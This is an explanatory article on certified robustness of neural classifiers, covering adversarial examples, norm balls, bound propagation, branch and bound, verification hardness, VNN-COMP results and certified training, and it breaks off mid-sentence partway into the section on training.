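# Certified robustness of neural classifiers: proving that no adversarial example exists within a given distance, with one model or several

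## What does a robustness certificate claim?

Machine-learning research on certified robustness tries to prove that a classifier's answer cannot change when someone alters its input slightly. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or files into harmless and malicious. Most of the work concerns neural networks, which are functions made of many simple layers. A training procedure fits the layers' numerical settings to labelled examples. For an image, the input x is a list of pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network f turns x into one score per class, and the predicted class F(x) is the class with the highest score. The margin is that score minus the second-highest score.

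Networks that do well on ordinary test images can fail on images that, to a person, look identical to those. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, shifted malicious inputs, within a maximum distance, in the direction that most quickly lowered the classifier's score for maliciousness. This easily evaded detectors of malicious PDF files. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. For every network and image they tried, they could find a barely visible change that flipped the answer. They named the resulting inputs "adversarial examples". An adversarial example is an input within a stated distance of a given one that the classifier labels differently. Random testing rarely finds such inputs. On handwritten digits,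 random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly labelled, while tailored changes roughly a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. More recently, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title about one common type of image network.

### What counts as a small change

A proof needs a definition of a "small" change, and researchers mostly use one of two. The L2 norm measures straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single value. All inputs within radius r of x form a norm ball around x. For an input with two values, the ball is a disc under L2 and a square under L-infinity.

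An L2 bound allows an attacker to make a few large changes or many small ones. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives examples for a radius of 1. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the attacker could change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25 each or a thousand by 8 each. An L-infinity bound of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8 at once.

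The conversion between the two depends on d, the number of values in the input. If no value changes by more than s, the squared changes add up to at most d·s², so the L2 distance is at most s√d. An L2 ball of radius r therefore contains the L-infinity ball of radius r/√d. It contains no larger one, because the L-infinity ball is a cube whose corners already touch the sphere. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard photograph collection, have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072 and √d ≈ 55.4. An L2 radius of 1 on such an image therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of only about 0.018, or 4.6/255. In the other direction, *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) calculates that covering an L-infinity ball of radius 2/255 takes an L2 radius of 0.4347, and covering one of radius 8/255 takes 1.739.

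The same L2 radius covers smaller changes to each value as images grow. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an L2 radius of 1 covers a change of about 0.66/255 to every value at once, less than one brightness step. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) gives the general formula for Lp norms, which add up the p-th powers of the changes. When p is at least 2, the radius shrinks by a factor of d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the number of values.

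An L-infinity certificate of radius r is also an L2 certificate of the same radius, since no single value can change by more than the total L2 distance. But when r is 8/255, that L2 radius is only about 0.03. On a CIFAR-10 image, neither the L2 ball of radius 1 nor the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains the other, so a certified figure is hard to interpret unless its norm is stated.

### The formal claim

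A certificate of radius r at an input x is a proof of this statement:

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

When the statement is true, the classifier is robust at x for that radius, whether or not anyone has proved it. Li, Xie and Li (2020) restate the problem as a minimisation in *SoK*, their survey of the field. For the class to defend, y, and each other class j, the problem is to find the minimum of f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) over the ball. If that minimum is above zero for every j, y has the highest score everywhere in the ball. A method can prove this without finding the exact minimum, because any provable lower bound above zero is enough.

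For example, a classifier with two input values and two classes, A and B, might compute the score of A minus the score of B as 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. At x = (2, 1) this difference is 5, so the classifier answers A with a margin of 5. The boundary between the classes is a straight line, and its exact L2 distance from x is the margin divided by the length of the vector (3, 4), which gives 5/5 = 1. In L-infinity, the attacker does best by lowering both values by the same amount s, which reduces the margin by 7s, so the exact distance is 5/7 ≈ 0.714.

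A deep network's boundary has no such simple formula, and a method will usually prove less than the true distance. The certified radius is the largest radius around an input within which a given method proves that the prediction stays constant, so it depends on the method as well as the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network may be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier like the one above is trivial to certify, but its boundary may lie so close to the inputs that the certified radii are tiny.

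### Sound, complete, deterministic, probabilistic

A method is sound if it never certifies an input whose ball contains an adversarial example. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves robustness or finds a counterexample.

For the two-value classifier, dividing the L2 radius of 1 by √2 gives an L-infinity certificate of radius 0.707. This conversion is sound but incomplete, because it fails to certify the input at radius 0.71 even though the true distance is 0.714 and the classifier is robust there. A complete method would certify 0.71, and at 0.72 it would return a counterexample such as (1.28, 0.28), where the margin of A over B is −0.04.

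When an incomplete method fails to certify an input, either the input is vulnerable or the bound was too loose, and the failure alone does not show which. Soundness is easy to achieve by itself, since a method that never certifies any input is sound. Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, calls such a method useless and asks for tightness as well, meaning that a method should certify as many of the truly robust cases as it can. A complete method certifies all of them, but this generally requires too much computation on large networks.

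A deterministic certificate holds with certainty, while a probabilistic one comes from a procedure that draws random samples and can err. If the ball contains an adversarial example, the procedure must decline to certify with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a small number fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. This probability is over the procedure's own random samples and the bound applies to every input, so an attacker cannot find an input whose chance of being wrongly certified exceeds α.

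Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose a weaker guarantee in exchange for speed. On average over future inputs, at most a share α will both pass the check and have a flipped prediction. This bound need not hold for any particular input, class or subgroup, so an unusual kind of input could fail much more often than α without violating the guarantee.

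The meaning of "exact" varies between papers. Cohen and colleagues use it for complete methods, while Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use it for deterministic ones. The same method can therefore be "exact" in one paper and "conservative" in the other.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The older way to test robustness, still in constant use, is to attack the classifier. An attack searches the ball for an adversarial example, usually by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the network's error fastest. Finding one proves that the classifier isn't robust at that input, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is, because the attack may have missed an example.

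*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how often the search for adversarial examples had been poor. It examined nine defences presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which came without proofs and claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the nine relied on disrupting the gradient, so standard attacks failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. Some of these defences included a step with no usable derivative, some added randomness at test time, and some ran computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded.

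The repairs were fairly simple. Some defences cleaned up each image before classifying it. Against these, the attackers ran the clean-up as normal but computed the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged, which was nearly true, and the search worked again. Within the distances the defenders had chosen, the attacks completely broke six of the seven defences, reducing four of them to 0% accuracy, and partially broke the seventh.

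One of the two defences that did not rely on spoiled gradients was adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed inputs found by an attack. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at an L-infinity radius of 0.031. That figure was more trustworthy than the others, but it still only measured robustness to the attacks of 2018. A defender has to rule out every adversarial input, because an attacker needs only one. Checking them one at a time is infeasible, since there are roughly 10^3,780 distinct images within 8/255 of a typical CIFAR-10 image at 8 bits per colour channel.

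### Three accuracies in a fixed order

Papers summarise robustness over a test set, and three figures are easy to confuse. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the method certifies at a stated radius. True robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which no adversarial example exists in the ball. Accuracy under attack is the share that the model still classifies correctly after a stated set of attacks. For one model, one test set, one norm and one radius:

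certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The left-hand inequality follows from soundness, since every input counted towards certified accuracy is robust. The right-hand one holds because no attack can find an adversarial example where none exists, so every robust input survives. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, an attack fools it on 25 of those 80, and a verifier certifies 40. True robust accuracy then lies between 40% and 55%. The 15 images in between are either robust without a proof or vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried. Stronger attacks can only lower the upper bound, and tighter proofs can only raise the lower bound.

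The ordering is guaranteed only if both figures come from the same model and radius and the certificates are correct. Rounding errors and sampling can make a certificate wrong. The upper figure also depends on which attacks are used. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports ordinary accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for networks trained to be provably robust, applies AutoAttack only to adversarially trained networks and a different combination of attacks to the rest.

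Certified accuracy is a statistic with the usual uncertainty, even though each certificate is a proof about one input. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks that differed only in the random seed used for training. Certified robustness varied between them far more than ordinary accuracy did, and by more than most published improvements. Seeds that gave above-average results on one test set did not reliably do so on a second. A gain of a point or two from a single training run is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

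### Stable does not mean correct

A robustness certificate does not show that a prediction is correct. If a network labels a cat "dog" by a wide margin, a certificate proves that it will also label every image within the certified distance "dog". Brau and colleagues note this in their definitions and add that certifying correctness would require the true label at prediction time, which no current approach comes close to supplying. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which is certifiably robust at every point but useless.

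Certified accuracy avoids this problem because researchers have the labels for the test set. The check that *CTBENCH* describes compares every other class with the true one, so a misclassified image cannot pass. A deployed system can't run this check because it doesn't have the true label.

### When the input may already be altered

Benchmarks compute certificates on clean test images, but a deployed system receives an input x̃ that an attacker may already have changed, and has no access to the clean original x. If the method certifies x̃ at radius r, every input within r of x̃ has the label F(x̃). If the attacker moved the input by at most r, x is one of those inputs, so F(x) = F(x̃). The operator therefore gets the label the model would have given x, even without knowing whether anyone tampered with the input. If the method does not certify x̃, the system can abstain by returning no label.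 *Beyond Robustness* (2021) gives the general recipe, in which any classifier answers inside a region where it is known to be stable and abstains elsewhere.

When the attacker can change the input in one direction only, the certificate has to cover the reverse changes, which lead from x̃ back to x. Zargarbashi and colleagues give the example of text, where an attacker who can insert words makes it necessary to cover deletions, since deleting the inserted words restores the original.

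Abstaining also allows a guarantee about the whole system rather than a single input. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) defines a system as globally robust at distance ε if no two inputs within ε of each other receive different labels, though either may receive none. Certifying every answered input at radius ε/2 is enough to guarantee this. If two answered inputs are within ε of each other, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so the underlying classifier gives all three the same label. Without abstaining, only a constant classifier could be globally robust, because any other has points arbitrarily close together with different labels.

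If a system abstains whenever it can't certify its prediction at radius r, an attacker can aim for refusals instead of errors. If a clean image's true radius is exactly r, no change of size r or less can flip its label, but such a change can push it close enough to the boundary that it no longer qualifies for a certificate of radius r. To rule that out for every change up to r, the prediction has to be constant within r of every possible altered image, and therefore within 2r of the original. So the system is sure to keep answering under attack only on inputs that are robust at twice the radius. As a rough guide to how many fewer inputs qualify when the radius doubles, the best certified accuracies of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0, though with different noise settings.

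All of this assumes that the attacker moved the input by no more than r. Cullen and colleagues point out that an input moved further can land well inside another class's region and earn a certificate there. That certificate is correct, but it covers the prediction the attacker caused. They argue that, because clean and altered inputs can both receive certificates, an operator can currently learn something reliable only when a certificate is absent. That seems too strong when something outside the model limits how far an input can move, and they grant that the prediction stays constant against an attacker who is known to be bounded. But the bound has to come from knowledge of the attacker, because the certified radius of a received input is no evidence of how far that input has already moved.

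## How can a computer rule out every input in a ball?

A ball holds too many inputs to check one by one, so a proof has to cover whole regions at a time. A verifier, the program that looks for such a proof, computes a limit that the margin cannot fall below anywhere in the region. If that limit is too loose, the verifier cuts the region into pieces and computes a new limit for each. A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how this works:

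h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

margin = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

ReLU(z), short for rectified linear unit, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second. At the input (0, 0), both neurons output 0, so the margin is 2.5. The L-infinity ball of radius 1 around that input is the square where x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1]. The network is robust in this ball if h₁ + h₂ stays below 2.5 at every point.

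### Two bounds that are too loose

The simplest method tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. Therefore h₁ + h₂ is at most 4 and the margin is at least −1.5. Because this lower bound is negative, it doesn't rule out an adversarial example.

No input brings the sum to 4. h₁ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), where h₂ = 0, and h₂ reaches 2 only at (1, −1), where h₁ = 0. Intervals lose the connection between h₁ and h₂ because they give each neuron's range separately.

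Linear bounds keep part of it. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Using this for both neurons gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

All of the improvement over intervals comes from the two x₂ terms cancelling. But this bound only guarantees that the margin is at least −0.5, so it fails too.

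The true maximum of the sum is 2. With both neurons on, the sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2, and with only one on, the sum is that neuron's output, also at most 2. The margin therefore never drops below 0.5, so the input is robust even though two sound methods failed to certify it.

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes the looseness by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Suppose the verifier starts with h₁.

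If h₁ is off, it contributes 0. Since h₂ is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5, and this case is finished.

If h₁ is on, it equals x₁ + x₂, but h₂ may still be on or off. Using the linear bound for h₂, the sum is at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1). This bound is too loose, so the verifier splits h₂ as well. With both on, the sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2. With h₁ on and h₂ off, the sum is x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. Both cases pass, so the proof is complete.

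Two neurons have four on/off patterns, but the search needed only three cases because the first covered two patterns without fixing h₂ as on or off. Since n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns, whether the method is usable on larger networks depends on how many patterns it can cover together in this way.

A verifier can also split the input range into pieces and bound each piece separately. Cutting this square once, at x₁ = 0.5, narrows the range of each neuron and so lowers the straight line above its graph. The linear bound on h₁ + h₂ is then about 2.14 on the left piece and 2.4 on the right, both below 2.5. Splitting works well for networks with a handful of inputs, but cutting each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

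The constant is 2.5 so that interval and linear bounds both fail to certify the input. Intervals would succeed if the constant were above 4, and linear bounds would succeed if it were above 3. The proof needs splitting, or something equally strong, only when the constant is between 2 and 3. These limits of 4, 3 and 2 grow in proportion to the radius, so with the constant at 2.5, each method certifies every radius below its value in the last column.

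| Method | Limit on h₁ + h₂ at radius 1 | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 4 | 0.625 |
| Linear bounds | 3 | 0.833 |
| Branch and bound | 2 (exact) | 1.25 (exact) |

### The same bounds in a deep network

Interval bound propagation repeats the first calculation layer by layer. Suppose the values entering a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, and the layer computes Wz + b. Its outputs have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. Applying ReLU to both ends of each interval gives the input to the next layer. The procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice. But each layer treats its incoming intervals as independent, so the bounds become increasingly loose with depth, and networks need special training before this method can certify much.

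*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) places such methods within abstract interpretation, a framework that program analysts developed for ordinary software. The analyst replaces a set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains it, then carries that shape through each operation without losing any possible value. Intervals need the least computation, and more precise shapes need more. The classical precise shapes suit neural networks poorly, because networks have very many non-linear steps and usually no loops. Several current verifiers use zonotopes, in which each neuron is a linear combination of shared unknowns plus its own error term. In the two-neuron network, each h becomes z/2 + 0.5 plus an error of at most 0.5, and the limit on the sum is again 3.

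CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) obtain their linear bounds by working backwards from the margin. The verifier writes the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer. To find a lower bound, it replaces each neuron with a line that lies above the neuron's graph if its coefficient is negative and below if it is positive. It then substitutes the formula for the previous layer and repeats until the bound depends only on the input. For the two-neuron network, this turns 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ into 0.5 − x₁.

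The last step is the linear problem from the previous section, whether the ball is L2 or L-infinity. Here x₁ is at most 1, so the lowest value is −0.5, as before.

The lines depend on the range [l, u] of each neuron's z, so the verifier needs those ranges first. It can find them with the same backward pass, started from each neuron in turn. If a range doesn't cross zero, the neuron is stable, meaning it is either on everywhere in the ball or off everywhere, and its ReLU adds no error. For example, in a ball of radius 0.2 around (1, 0), both neurons are always on. The margin is then exactly 2.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.1, so the linear method certifies the ball. The interval method still fails because it only shows that the margin is at least −0.3. Small balls are easier to certify largely because they leave fewer neurons unstable.

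For an unstable neuron, the best line above the graph of ReLU(z) is fixed, but any line αz with α between 0 and 1 can serve as the line below it. CROWN and DeepPoly set α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller gap. α-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks, to raise the final bound.

The best slope α can lie strictly between 0 and 1. For example, ReLU(z) − z/2 has a true minimum of 0 on [−2, 2]. Both α = 0 and α = 1 give a lower bound of −1, while α = 0.5 gives exactly 0. Every allowed slope produces a valid bound, so stopping the optimisation early makes the bound looser but still valid.

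The triangle relaxation uses all the available lines at once:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a plot of h against z, these three inequalities enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of ReLU over the range. A linear-programming solver can find the lowest margin possible when every neuron satisfies its inequalities. Given the same ranges, backward linear bounds are never tighter than the solver's bound, but they need no solver and run much faster on graphics processors. On the two-neuron network, the solver also gives a bound of 3.

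### Encoding the exact problem

A single yes-or-no variable per neuron makes the triangle exact. Let a be 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, and since h ≥ z, h must equal z. With a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, and since h ≥ 0, h must equal 0. A solver for mixed-integer programs, which combine continuous and whole-number variables, can then find the true minimum of the margin.

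These solvers do branch and bound themselves. They first let a take any value between 0 and 1, which reduces the four inequalities to the triangle. They then fix the a variables one at a time until the bound is good enough. The limits l and u affect the speed considerably. With l = −10 and u = 10 in place of −2 and 2, the encoding of the two-neuron network would still be exact, but the first relaxation would allow h₁ + h₂ to reach 11 instead of 3. α,β-CROWN, currently the leading verifier, therefore computes tight ranges by bound propagation before it passes a smaller network to a mixed-integer solver.

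*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is another exact method. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by giving each neuron two variables, one for its z and one for its output. The algorithm lets the two variables be inconsistent temporarily and repairs the inconsistencies as it searches for a counterexample. It splits a neuron into cases only when necessary. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex proved properties of 300-neuron prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

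### What NP-completeness implies

Splitting every neuron of a 300-neuron network could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that exponential growth is probably unavoidable in the worst case. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it, but a fast method for always finding one would also give a fast way to solve every other problem in the class NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

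Their proof translates 3-SAT formulas into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not r" becomes 1 − r. The neuron ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)) then outputs 0 if the example clause holds and 1 if it fails. Adding up the outputs of one such neuron per clause gives the number of failed clauses.

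The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, and the proof has to exclude those. The construction Katz and colleagues give for this step mistakenly admits values in the middle of the range. The theorem still holds, and Sälzer and Lange published a repaired proof in 2021. One fix is to add, for each variable x, the term x − ReLU(2x − 1), which equals the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.

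The total is now a margin in the sense used here. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only at an assignment that satisfies the formula. The allowed inputs form an L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every value is 0.5. Proving that the margin stays positive in that ball amounts to proving that the formula has no solution, so certifying robustness is as hard as proving that no solution exists, even with one hidden layer.

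So unless P equals NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that any particular trained network is hard to verify. It also doesn't rule out incomplete methods that are fast and usually succeed. A counterexample is a single input that anyone can check quickly, whereas a proof of robustness may have to record a very large number of cases.

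In experiments by Katz and colleagues, Reluplex always split far fewer than all 300 neurons. They tested robustness at five input points of one ACAS Xu network. At one of these, the proof took 6 seconds for an L-infinity radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for a radius of 0.1. At another, Reluplex found a counterexample at radius 0.05 in 24 seconds but took 609 seconds to prove that none exists at 0.025. Queries tend to be slow when the radius is close to the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because a little looseness is then enough to make the bound inconclusive.

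Verification has since become much faster. Each year, a competition called VNN-COMP runs many verifiers on the same questions, using hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 186 questions about the 45 ACAS Xu networks, some of which originally took days or never finished. Three verifiers answered all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The competition also includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much like the construction above. Four verifiers solved all 100, so random formulas of this size are evidently not the worst case.

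### The convex relaxation barrier

In 2019, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, by Salman and colleagues, gave evidence that most splitting would still be needed even with better linear bounds. It showed that the existing methods based on linear relaxation all fit one framework, in which the verifier replaces each non-linear step, taken by itself, with a convex region. For ReLU, the best such region is the triangle. Salman and colleagues then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve this best version exactly on networks that classify digits and small photographs. The results were not much better than those of faster methods, and they left most of the gap between what the relaxations could certify and what attacks could break.

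The two-neuron network shows why. At x = (1, 0), both neurons output 1, but the triangle for each one also allows 1.5, because the point (1, 1.5) lies on the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2). The triangles allow both neurons to take this false value at the same input, which makes the sum 3. No choice of slopes can rule this out, because (1, 1.5) satisfies every valid convex constraint on a single neuron.

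One way past the barrier is to constrain several neurons together. Everywhere in the square,

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.

This inequality holds in each of the four on/off patterns. With both neurons on, for example, the left side is 2x₁, which is at most x₁ + 1 because x₁ is at most 1. The inequality limits the sum to 2, the exact answer, without any splitting. In a large network, useful inequalities are hard to find because the number of possible groups of neurons is enormous. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, two components of α,β-CROWN, add such inequalities to bound propagation. They are called cutting planes, and solvers for integer programs have long used them.

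Splitting also gets past the barrier, because fixing a neuron on or off replaces its triangle with a line segment. When every neuron is fixed, the network is linear on the remaining region, so a linear program settles the case exactly. This makes branch and bound complete for ReLU networks. With curved functions such as the sigmoid, splitting narrows the gap between the function and its bounds but never produces an exactly linear piece. GenBaB extends α,β-CROWN to these functions.

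The competition results give a rough measure of what splitting adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in 2026, attacks the network and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, but does not split. On sentence classifiers with 128 hidden neurons, 418 of the 1,080 properties are true. SuperSimple proved 161 of these, while α,β-CROWN, which also splits, proved all 418. On malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 of 121 properties, so splitting was hardly necessary. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which is a handicap on large networks but probably matters little on ones as small as the sentence classifiers.

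### How α,β-CROWN combines these methods

Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers called a linear-programming solver for every case. α,β-CROWN instead uses bound propagation, which consists of large matrix operations that run well on a graphics processor. The α refers to the slope optimisation, and the β to the part that handles a problem created by splitting.

Once the verifier assumes that h₁ is off, it can also use the fact that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Ordinary bound propagation cannot use this condition, because its last step minimises or maximises over the whole ball. β-CROWN includes the condition through a multiplier β ≥ 0. Suppose the verifier needs an upper limit on x₁ + 0.5x₂ in this case. The maximum over the whole square is 1.5. Wherever h₁ is off, −β(x₁ + x₂) is zero or positive, so adding it to the expression cannot make the limit too low. With β = 0.5 the expression becomes 0.5x₁, whose maximum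 over the square is 0.5, the exact maximum for this case. The verifier tunes the β values and the slopes together by gradient steps.

The remaining work is managing the cases, which has a large effect on speed. The verifier keeps a list of unfinished cases, chooses neurons to split, and drops each case once its lower limit is positive. NeuralSAT, another verifier, also uses a technique from logic solvers. After it rules out a combination of on and off choices, it records the conflict so that it can skip other cases containing the same combination.

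### What verifiers can settle now

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The competition had 16 regular sets of questions, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The networks ranged from about 100 adjustable parameters to 138 million. Whoever proposed a set chose the time limit for each question, up to a total of six hours per set. Some questions concerned aircraft maintenance or power grids instead of adversarial examples, but they have a similar mathematical form.

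A proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, no answer earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers then rescaled each set so that the best verifier received 100. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. Its total rose to 1,600 when the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences in counterexamples. Because scores are relative to the best verifier on each set, a perfect total is possible even when many questions stay open. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 questions, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples.

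The 2026 edition had 24 regular sets, containing 3,373 questions, and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 out of 2,400. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. Vibecheck combines most of the methods described above and gave no wrong answers. PyRAT came third with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT fourth with 1,725.5. The sets differ too much between the two years for the totals to measure progress.

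α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 regular questions correctly, or 94%. It settled 13 of the 24 sets completely. Of the 209 questions it did not settle, 190 came from just five sets, all of them about image classifiers. The table gives its results on those five and on four others for comparison.

| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Not settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
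| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 of 200 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 of 180 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained for provability | not listed | 360 s | 27 | 11 | 22 of 60 |
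| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 of 45 |
| VGGNet16, ImageNet | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 of 18 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 of 1,080 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGGNet16, though some of those questions allow changes to only a single pixel. Far more questions remained open for the vision transformers, which are about two thousand times smaller. These have only two or three layers, but transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. ACT, a verifier that came tenth overall, reported all 200 transformer properties as proved, but that result needs confirmation because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The people who proposed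 this set also removed nearly all images with adversarial examples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

The table's proportions are also not certified accuracies, because several sets deliberately omit easy questions. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the proposers had already removed images that plain CROWN could certify. For the classifiers trained for provability, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. He then chose 60 questions spread across the range of running times, including 18 that had timed out. Given that selection, 22 open questions out of 60 is about what one would expect.

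The full run of 60,000 questions is more informative about ordinary use. The verifier left 2,994 of them, or 5%, undecided. The share ranged from 1.3% for the two networks trained on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 to 14.3% for a wide network trained at 2/255. The wide network had the highest ordinary accuracy of the six, at 85.4%, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 60.3% of its test images. If all the undecided images were robust, the figure would be 74.6%. A smaller network trained at the same radius had lower ordinary accuracy, at 83.5%, but higher certified accuracy, at 66.0%. Counting its undecided images as robust would raise that to 72.6%, so even after 1,000 seconds per image it is unclear which of the two networks is more robust.

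## How are networks trained so that the bounds succeed?

The verifier could settle most questions about those six networks only because of how they were trained. Certified training lowers a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, or an approximation of that bound, which moves the network towards weights that give tight bounds. Without it, bounds on networks of this size are almost always too loose to prove robustness. Adversarial training doesn't fix this. *CTBENCH* ran a verifier on the first ten test images for each of its adversarially trained networks, with 1,000 seconds per image, and certified none.

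Intervals widen rapidly with depth. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found that most linear layers multiply the width by 10 to 100. A ReLU layer roughly halves wide intervals, which is too little to compensate. Even at a factor of 10, seven linear layers with ReLUs between them would widen an interval about 156,000 times. An uncertainty of 2/255 in each pixel would then become more than 1,000 in each score. Splitting can't tighten these bounds enough, because nearly every neuron is unstable and there are too many cases to check.

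### What training can change

Adding one adjustable weight, a, to the two-neuron network shows what training can do about this:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + a·x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − a·x₂)

margin = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

The original network has a = 1. In the square of radius 1 around (0, 0), the true maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 2 for every a between 0 and 1, so the lowest margin is always 0.5. But intervals limit each neuron to 1 + a, which proves only that the margin is at least 0.5 − 2a. This bound is −1.5 at a = 1 and becomes positive once a is below 0.25. Training that raises the interval bound will therefore push a towards zero. This makes the network easier to certify but no more robust at this input, and at a = 0 the network ignores x₂.

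### The worst-case loss and its two estimates

Training normally lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for an input x with label y is

L(x, y) = ln(1 + Σ exp(f_i(x) − f_y(x))),

where the sum runs over every class i other than y. Training for robustness would ideally lower the worst-case loss, the largest value in the ball:

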